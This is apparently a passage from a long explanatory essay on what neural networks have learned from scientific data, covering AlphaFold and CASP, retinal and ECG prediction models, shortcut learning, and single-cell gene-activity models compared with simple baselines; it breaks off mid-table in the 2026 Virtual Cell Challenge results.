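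Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from its gene, but finding the protein's shape takes far more work. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein, measure how X-rays scatter off it, and use some theory to work out the positions of the atoms from that pattern. A single structure can take months or years of effort, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2.

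Researchers therefore spent more than 50 years trying to compute the shape from the sequence. One approach was to simulate the physical forces between the atoms, but the simulations need too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins, and the formulas for the forces are not accurate enough. The other approach was to look for clues in a protein's evolutionary relatives.

AlphaFold 2 learned from two kinds of data:

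| | Measured structures | Gene sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Protein Data Bank, a public archive | Big Fantastic Database and three others |
| Size | About 100,000 different proteins | 2.2 billion sequences in the largest, grouped into 66 million families |
| Content | Positions of atoms | Order of amino acids |

The largest database alone has about 22,000 protein sequences for every protein with a known structure. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 170,000 structures, which is higher than the number of proteins behind this ratio, presumably because the archive often holds several structures of the same protein. Many of the sequences come from DNA that researchers extracted from soil or seawater, so they belong to organisms that nobody has studied or even named.

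### What related sequences reveal

Suppose that in some protein, a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 87, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes position 87 positive would repair it. Over millions of years, the surviving versions might look like this:

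| Species | Position 12 | Position 87 |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | negative |
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | positive |
| D | negative | positive |

The two positions are far apart along the chain, but they change together because they are neighbours in the folded protein. One way to measure the connection is mutual information, the number of bits that one position reveals about the other:

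I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of species with a at the first position and b at the second. In the example, each of the two combinations has a share of ½, and each charge has a share of ½ at each position, so I is 1 bit. If the positions varied independently, I would be zero.

In real sequences, two positions can change together even if they don't touch. Species C and D might share both changes only because they inherited them from the same ancestor, or the two positions might both touch a third. Earlier programs used fixed statistics to correct for this, while AlphaFold 2 learns which patterns indicate contact.

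### How AlphaFold 2 works

1. A search program finds related sequences in the databases and lines them up, so that each column holds the same position in different species. It also looks for measured structures of close relatives, which AlphaFold can use as templates.
2. AlphaFold sets up two tables. The sequence table has a row for each related protein and a column for each position. The pair table has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a chain of 300 amino acids, and comes to represent how the two positions lie relative to each other.
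3. The two tables pass through 48 blocks of the network, which exchange information between them. Columns that change together in the sequence table alter the matching entry in the pair table. The pair table in turn influences which positions the network compares when it next processes the sequences.
4. The structure module turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece that it can move and rotate, and starts with all of them at the same point. The pieces do not have to stay joined while they move, so the module can adjust one part of the chain without dragging the rest along.
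5. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It also estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

Part of the third step keeps the pair table consistent. If position 12 is close to 87, and 87 is close to 140, then 12 cannot be far from 140:

distance(12, 140) ≤ distance(12, 87) + distance(87, 140)

The network therefore updates the entry for each pair by looking at the other two sides of every triangle that includes it.

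During training, the program compares each predicted structure with the measured one from the point of view of every amino acid in turn:

error = average over all i and k of min( cap, distance between predicted and true position of atom i, as seen from amino acid k )

The cap limits the penalty for atoms that are far out of place. The comparison accounts for which way each amino acid faces, so it also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which is impossible using only the distances between atoms.

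Training also includes a self-supervised task. The program hides or changes some amino acids in the aligned sequences, and the network has to restore them. This teaches the network how positions depend on each other without using any measured structures.

Jumper and colleagues also used sequences with no measured structure to train AlphaFold. They trained one version, had it predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins, and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank. The second network could learn the first one's mistakes, but it saw cropped chains and fewer related sequences, so it had to reach the same answer from less information, and its accuracy improved considerably.

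The main stage of training took about a week and the final stage took four more days, on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Training on a large share of public video would take far more computation.

### What human theory supplied

AlphaFold's designers built some scientific knowledge into the system rather than have it learn everything from data. The search for related proteins relies on the theory that similar proteins descend from common ancestors. The triangle updates are based on geometry, as is the structure module's rule that rotating the whole protein must not change the answer. Late in training, a penalty discourages impossible bond lengths and angles.

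Most of this theory describes space and the chemistry of the chain. It does not explain why a protein folds one way and not another. Jumper and colleagues point out that AlphaFold places hydrogen bonds well, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. A conventional physics program removes small violations of chemistry from the final structure, but it does not make the prediction more accurate.

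The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, summarizes the results as many separate mechanisms whose contributions largely add together. So the data did not depend on any single human insight to be useful.

### The blind test

Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have solved or are about to solve but have not published, so nobody can have trained a method on them. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups send in their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures.

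A common measure is the global distance test (GDT). The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If every amino acid is within 2 ångströms but only half are within 1, the score is (50 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 87.5.

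DeepMind first won CASP in 2018 with an earlier system, AlphaFold, by a clear but not overwhelming margin. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far they score above the average on each protein. On proteins without known relatives to copy from, AlphaFold scored 52.8 and the runner-up 36.6, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

AlphaFold 2 was a completely different model. In 2020 its typical error for the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports a summed ranking score of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the second-placed group, led by David Baker. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold 2's accuracy at almost 90%, up from at most 60% for earlier systems.

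CASP accepts predictions from automatic servers and from groups whose experts may adjust the results by hand. AlphaFold 2 beat both. DeepMind entered in the second category, so its experts could also adjust their predictions, but the margin was far larger than hand adjustments had ever produced.

The result also held outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that became public after the training cutoff and had no close relatives in the training data. Hassabis and Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

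### CASP since 2020

In 2022 the biggest gains were in predicting complexes, in which several chains fit together. Most of the successful methods built on AlphaFold 2. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) reports signs of "a performance plateau" in 2024.

For single proteins, the plateau is mostly a sign of success. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that for every protein domain in the 2024 round, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, argues that predictions for most single proteins probably agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Details such as irregular stretches of chain and shapes that change when another protein attaches are harder to predict.

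Human experts no longer add much to structure predictions for single proteins. In CASP's *groups analysis*, the top two entries came from one laboratory. Its automatic server averaged a GDT of 87.61 over 84 protein domains, and its entry in the category that allows human adjustment averaged 87.56.

Experts still help predict the structures of protein complexes. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) found that methods based on AlphaFold made progress on complexes, especially with expert guidance. Automation may be catching up, since *AF3Complex yields improved structural predictions of protein complexes* describes a later program that beat every automatic entry on two of nine complexes from the 2024 round of the competition. But the program made those predictions after the competition, which is an easier test than a blind one.

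Antibodies are among the hardest cases. An antibody has to fit a particular target, such as a protein on a virus, and its binding loops vary so much that evolutionary relatives give few clues about where they will attach. In 2024 the group of Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda had the best results on antibodies, modelling more than 60% of the cases successfully. Instead of relying mainly on AlphaFold, they used docking, which tries many ways of fitting two molecules together and scores each one, partly with formulas inspired by physics. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* describes some antibody predictions that are now useful to the laboratories that solved the structures, but others still put the antibody in the wrong place.

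Deep learning has also had limited success predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. In 2024, neural networks usually did no better than older methods, and both were very inaccurate when no similar structure was known. Predictions for small molecules attached to proteins, which matter most for drug design, were often less accurate than experiments.

CASP chose the 2026 targets to focus on these weaknesses. The conference began in Rome on 30 November, and the first published account of the results comes from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best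 structure.

Xinhua got its information from the Tianjin centre and gives only rankings, so the team's first place for immune complexes could still mean that no one predicts them well. For complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, the team claims first place only among automatic servers, so a group with human guidance may have done better.

### Did AlphaFold learn physics?

*Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* reviews evidence that it did.

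 This 2022 review credits James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov with finding that AlphaFold can learn a highly accurate energy function. In physics, a folded protein usually rests in the shape with the lowest free energy, so predicting its structure means solving:

structure = the shape that minimises E(shape, sequence)

Predicting a protein's structure involves scoring possible shapes and searching through an enormous number of them. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate structures without any related sequences and found that its confidence closely tracked how near each candidate was to the real structure. They concluded that AlphaFold had learned to score shapes and that it needs the related sequences mainly to find a starting point for the search.

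This would explain why AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Having more than 100 improves it little. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, AlphaFold may be able to recognise the correct shape of a protein with no related sequences but fail to find it. Without this explanation, the drop looks like evidence that AlphaFold relies on evolutionary patterns rather than physics, because the laws of physics apply equally to such a protein.

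Their experiment does not show, though, whether the scores reflect physics or only resemblance to shapes in the Protein Data Bank. A model that had learned only resemblance would also rank good candidates above bad ones. To find out, researchers need cases in which physics and resemblance would lead to different rankings.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict the structure of a protein together with the small molecule that binds to it. In one test, they took a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP, and had the models predict the structure again.

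| Replacement | Expected effect | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Little left to hold the ATP | All four kept it in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | No room for the ATP | Two left it entirely inside the pocket, some with atoms overlapping |
| Amino acids with dissimilar properties | Wrong shape and chemistry | The models kept it in the original pocket |

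The ATP complex was in the models' training data, but three of the four behaved the same way with a complex that was not. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions for the unaltered proteins, 78% placed the molecule correctly. After the changes, it still put the molecule in the same place in 42% to 52% of cases, although there was now little reason for the molecule to bind there.

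The main objection to the test is that these proteins are very unlike anything in nature. The Protein Data Bank records molecules that bind, so the models were trained on almost no examples of molecules that don't. A model asked to place such a molecule may reasonably choose the pocket where similar proteins hold it. But a model that had learned the forces involved would not need such examples, and it would certainly not put two atoms in the same place.

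The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues attached extra chemical groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its pocket. A model called Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after they added the first group, while AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually as they added more.

These results are also compatible with those of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who studied how AlphaFold 2 folds a single chain. A model could learn to approximate the forces within proteins well from 100,000 examples without learning much about how proteins interact with small molecules, which are far more varied. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation. It found that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on how similar a complex is to their training data, and identified the scarcity of that data as a major cause.

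High scores on standard tests can hide this problem. In one test, AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule correctly in about 93% of cases when given the binding pocket, compared with about 60% for a conventional physics-based docking program. That makes it the better tool for familiar kinds of complex, but the physics program does not depend on similar examples. Newer test sets are designed to measure the difference. OpenBind, for example, released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, along with an open model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

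AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than experts do, but it has not given them a new law. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold does not derive structures from a compact theory of folding. AlphaFold also predicts only the finished shape, not how the chain folds into it.

### Can a language model do the same?

Engadget reports that Google broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026 and moved many of its members to Gemini. General language models have since begun to take on some of AlphaFold's tasks, which allows a direct comparison between learning mostly from text and learning from measurements.

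In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design new proteins using only reasoning and general programming tools. Of 322 small proteins based on the designs, 35 showed signs of binding to their targets in the laboratory, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. Specialised protein models helped supply the sequences and choose which designs to test.

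The language models did much worse at AlphaFold's own task, predicting whole structures from sequences. An internal OpenAI model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and scores below about 0.5 usually mean the wrong fold. ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93. The language model scored this low even though its training text presumably included a great deal of what people have written about proteins.

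The comparison is imperfect. Structure files and gene sequences are available online as text, so a language model may have trained on some of the same measurements. Some scientists suspect that its successes partly reproduce that data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. ESMFold2 was also designed and trained for this one task. But Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately when they could not. Evidently, what the agents had already learned could not replace the measurements.

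### Why proteins were a favourable case

The task had an unusually clear target because a protein sequence usually folds into one main shape, and a program can score a prediction against that shape atom by atom. CASP gave everyone the same blind test every two years, so researchers could tell which ideas worked.

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which held decades of protein structures that laboratories had measured, checked and shared in a common format. The archive contains only the proteins that people chose to study and managed to measure. AlphaFold learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in that archive, which is not always the shape a protein takes in a living cell.

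The third advantage was evolution. Organisms whose essential proteins stopped working left no descendants, so each surviving sequence records the result of a kind of experiment. David Silver, who agrees with Sutton that AI must learn from its own actions, also helped develop AlphaFold 2. That system never ran an experiment, but it could learn from billions of trials that had already taken place through evolution.

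When Jumper and colleagues removed either of the two main databases of environmental DNA, the average GDT fell by less than a point, because each could largely replace the other. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and most of that loss came from a few proteins whose scores fell by more than 20 points.

Few other scientific problems offer all three advantages. RNA has far fewer measured structures, and antibodies lack a useful evolutionary record of what they bind to. Whole cells have no single correct shape to predict, and models of them have been even less successful than models of RNA and antibodies.

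## Medical images that reveal what doctors had not described

AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, but neural networks have also found information in medical images that doctors had not known to look for. The clearest example is a network that researchers at Google trained to tell men from women using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists had examined such photographs for years without learning to do this.

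### Age, sex and blood pressure from a photograph

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and other traits from photographs of the retina. They used about 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye damage, and others were volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-term health study.

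Some of the predictions were yes-or-no questions, which the researchers scored by the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table shows results for 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers whose photographs were not used to train the network.

| Prediction | Network | Without the photograph |
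|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.3 years off | 7.1 years off |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg off | 14.6 mmHg off |
| Body mass index | 3.3 off | 3.6 off |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |

The network predicted age and sex impressively well, but its other predictions were much weaker. Its blood pressure predictions levelled off above about 150 mmHg, where accuracy matters most to a doctor. For body mass index, it did little better than guessing the average for everyone.

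Poplin and colleagues also predicted who would have a serious event such as a heart attack within five years. The network's AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. But age alone gave 0.66, and only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so the photograph may have added little beyond revealing the patient's age.

The network could outperform doctors at recognising sex because its labels came from patient records and, for blood pressure, from measurements, so the imitation ceiling did not apply. If the labels had been ophthalmologists' guesses of each patient's sex from the photographs, the network would have learned to copy guesses that were no better than chance. A language model would have been unlikely to learn how to recognise sex in these images from ophthalmology textbooks, because textbook authors did not know how to do it.

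Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later came close, with an AUC of 0.93 from 84,743 photographs. The model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on UK Biobank to 78.6% on photographs from an outside eye clinic. Most of the drop came from patients with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. In healthy eyes, accuracy was still 85.4%.

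### Heart traces and sleep recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to measure how well the heart pumps. In 2019, Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on ECGs from 44,959 patients, using ultrasound measurements as the labels. It detected weak pumping with an AUC of 0.93. Some of its apparent mistakes were early warnings, since patients with a normal ultrasound were about four times as likely to develop weak pumping later if the network had flagged them than if it had not.

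Clinical trials have since tested whether such predictions help patients. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the Mayo network's results or to work as usual. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the results and 1.6% of the others, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 hospital patients, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a different network, which warned doctors when an ECG suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was only just statistically significant, but few medical AI systems have any trial evidence that they reduce deaths.

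Sleep clinics also collect far more data than doctors use. They record a patient's brain, heart, muscles and breathing overnight, but *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* notes that doctors often reduce the recording to one number, a measure of how often breathing stops or becomes shallow. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. It first learned, without labels, to match signals from the same moment, such as heartbeat and breathing. The researchers then used health records to train it to predict later diagnoses.

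SleepFM ranked patients' risk well for 130 of the 1,041 conditions tested, including dementia and heart failure. But the model also received each patient's age and sex, and some of its best results probably depend on them. For example, its AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but only men get prostate cancer, and most of them are older. A fairer test is to compare SleepFM with a model given only a patient's age, sex, race and body mass index.

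| Average AUC | Without sleep data | Sleep data only | SleepFM with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Circulatory conditions | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Neurological conditions | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The recordings helped most with neurological conditions, which makes sense because they include brain activity. Some patients may already have been ill without knowing it when they were recorded, since Thapa and colleagues counted any diagnosis made more than seven days after the recording as a future one. Most of the patients had gone to a clinic because of suspected sleep problems or other illness, so the results might not apply to the general population.

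### Shortcut learning

A model can also score well by relying on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the type of scanner. This is called shortcut learning. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 10 do. A model that gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score would have an AUC of:

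(300/310) × (990/1,690) + ½ × [(300/310) × (700/1,690) + (10/310) × (990/1,690)] ≈ 0.78

The first part covers pairs with a sick patient from hospital A and a healthy one from hospital B, which the model ranks correctly. The part in square brackets covers pairs from the same hospital, where the scores tie and count as half right. The model would reach 0.78 without using any information from the lungs, but within either hospital it would do no better than guessing.

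The most thorough search for shortcuts concerned a finding that surprised radiologists. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. They treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, so a shortcut seemed a likely explanation. They tested several:

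| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of one hospital | Test on X-rays from other hospitals | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body weight | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Different rates of disease | Use only X-rays with no disease found | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightness that shows dense bone | about 0.95 |
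| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and build | 0.65 at most |

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also did well. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough. The networks even worked on X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out the simplest shortcuts but could not find what the networks were using.

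Part of the answer may be how staff take and process the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites later research, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which found that adjusting for such settings also reduced the number of illnesses that AI missed in some groups. Settings can vary on the same machine, so the single-machine test could not rule them out. The networks found real information in the files, but some of it may reflect how the image was taken rather than the patient's body.

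*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that race could be predicted from the internal representations of a network trained only to find disease, with an AUC of 0.86. This is a practical danger. If such a network made more mistakes with Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice.

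The retinal finding on sex has held up better. It appeared in photographs from different cameras and countries, and it remained in healthy eyes, so differences in rates of eye disease cannot explain it. People have also identified some of the signs.

### Teaching the retinal signs to people

A model can predict a patient's sex better than doctors can without giving them a new concept. Poplin and colleagues took a first step towards such a concept by making heat maps of the parts of each photograph that most influenced the prediction. For sex, these mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the heat maps don't show whether the disc's size, colour or edge matters.

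Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such pictures as a source of hypotheses and then tested those hypotheses without the network:

1. They trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied its heat maps, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions had thicker vessels and a sharper optic disc. From this they wrote down 14 specific differences to check.
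3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine were statistically significant.
4. They measured those nine in 400 more photographs, and five held up.

Men's eyes had longer blood vessels than women's, with more branches and junctions. The vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The differences between men and women shrank in the second check. Men averaged 371 vessel junctions and women 327 in the first set, compared with 349 and 333 in the second, where individuals of the same sex typically varied by about 55 either way. No single sign can therefore identify a person's sex reliably.

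Delavari and colleagues then showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much as the ophthalmologists.

Accuracy at choosing between two pictures measures the same thing as AUC, so the scores can be roughly compared. The trained ophthalmologists scored 0.66. The network that inspired the lesson scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so people recovered much of what it had learned. But that network was trained on only about 3,300 images. Poplin and colleagues' larger network scored 0.97, and most of what it uses is still unexplained.

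It is also unclear how much the five signs helped, because the experiment had no group that practised without hearing about them. The training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, and people can learn to tell categories apart from examples without being able to explain how.

Researchers can also find differences between male and female eyes without looking inside a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined measurements ophthalmologists already knew how to make, such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the optic disc. Together, these measurements predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78. The networks' main contribution here may have been to show that the differences existed.

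### Candidate markers from inside a blood-test model

Newer methods examine a model's internal representations more directly. In 2026, the AI company Goodfire applied one to Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break Pleiades's representations into separate features. They then calculated which features contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

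DNA fragment length could plausibly reflect disease. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools, and a typical fragment is 167 letters long, the length associated with one spool. Fragment lengths therefore carry information about how a cell packed its DNA and how it died. Cancer researchers already use these lengths, but according to Goodfire nobody had studied them systematically for Alzheimer's.

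Goodfire tested the idea without Pleiades by building a simple statistical model from 11 measurements of fragment length. The researchers chose these from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. On 25 people from a separate study, the model's AUC was 0.78. Chemical marks on the DNA, which the researchers had expected to matter most, gave an AUC of only 0.55.

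With so few people, however, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for chemical marks. They overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better marker. The simple model did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that the pattern it used is specific to Alzheimer's.

Goodfire acknowledges that shortcut learning remains possible. For instance, if a clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the fragments might differ for that reason alone. Inspecting the model can show that it relies on fragment length, but finding out why length is related to the disease requires further experiments. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way.

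MIT's Picower Institute makes the more ambitious claim that another model, FINGERS-7B, has identified new markers of Alzheimer's at a stage that can precede memory problems by a decade or more. To confirm that such a marker predicts memory loss, researchers would need blood samples taken from people while they were healthy and records of which of them became ill years later.

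## Cell measurements and planetary orbits: what prediction missed

Networks trained on medical images found signs that doctors had never described. Models trained on two other large datasets, one of gene activity in millions of cells and one of simulated planetary orbits, learned less than researchers had hoped.

### Models trained on millions of cells

A liver cell and a nerve cell contain the same genes but use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, so the number of RNA copies shows how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in thousands of cells at once, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each of roughly 20,000 genes.

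Two of the best-known models trained on such tables are scGPT and Geneformer, which each learned from about 30 million cells. In self-supervised training, they learn to predict hidden parts of a cell's gene activity. Researchers hoped this would teach a model how genes influence each other, so that it could predict the effects of altering one. They could then use a reliable model to screen thousands of possible drug targets before testing any in a laboratory.

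### A comparison with simple formulas

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested scGPT, Geneformer, three similar models and two other neural networks. The data came from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated the test five times with different random halves.

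One rival was a formula that adds up the effects of the two single changes:

activity after changing A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

If a gene's activity is normally 2.0 on a logarithmic scale, and rises to 2.5 after changing A and 2.3 after changing B, the formula adds both increases to the normal level and predicts 2.8 after changing both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula, even though it uses no data on pairs.

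Adding works well because few genes respond to a pair of changes in a surprising way. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from the formula among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The formula can't predict any of these departures, so the neural networks could have improved on it here, but none was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts normal activity. That rule implies that the two changes cancel each other's effects, which is sometimes roughly right. The networks rarely predicted that two changes would strengthen each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

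The second test was to predict the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the same result for every gene, the average across all the alterations in the training data. A second baseline described each gene with ten numbers and fitted a linear formula to them. No neural network consistently outperformed either baseline.

The researchers also put the gene descriptions that scGPT and a similar model had learned into the linear formula. The resulting predictions beat the average but did not consistently beat those made with descriptions calculated from the much smaller training set. The best results came from describing each altered gene by how a different type of cell had responded to the same alteration. So data from experiments in one other type of cell was more useful than what the models had learned from millions of unaltered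 cells.

The comparison was careful, and the researchers had asked the models' developers to check their code. But the comparison covered only four datasets, most of them from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had left out of its training because such cells have many mutations.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best neural networks. *Systema* found that scGPT and two other networks performed about as well as simple averages across ten datasets.

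### Disputes over scores and noise

Some researchers think the scoring is at fault. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer comparisons in which the pretrained models do better on certain measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice of measure matters because most genes hardly change in any one experiment. In workshop slides, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) note that noise can swamp the signal in a score that covers every gene. But a score that covers only the genes that changed most doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. They suggest predicting something of direct interest instead, such as whether cells will multiply.

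Noise may also limit what models can learn. Many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, so a zero in the data may mean that a gene was inactive or that the method missed its RNA. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds models of cells, announced a study of more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level. Models of gene activity got worse as noise increased, following a regular curve, while models of protein sequences tolerated the error rates of modern sequencing. If this is right, measuring each cell more thoroughly could help more than measuring more cells.

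### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual competition in 2025 to settle such questions with a blind test. For the first round, it altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines on every measure. The winning team said the same about purely AI-based methods and added ordinary statistics to its neural network.

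The first round also showed how easily a score can mislead. Almost every entry had a larger average error than a simple baseline, but the rules did not penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of these rewarded teams for exaggerating the size of every predicted change. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that participants found that suitably transformed random data could sometimes outscore the best models.

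The 2026 round used six measures and a harder task, which Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes. Teams saw only unaltered cells from six new cell lines (populations that laboratories keep growing) and had to predict what would happen when researchers reduced the activity of particular genes. They could train on any other data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the leading scores:

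| Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines | 0.4399 | Its own large collection of gene-alteration experiments |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| Xaira, a drug company | 0.3263 | A model pretrained on over 37 million cells, many from its own experiments |

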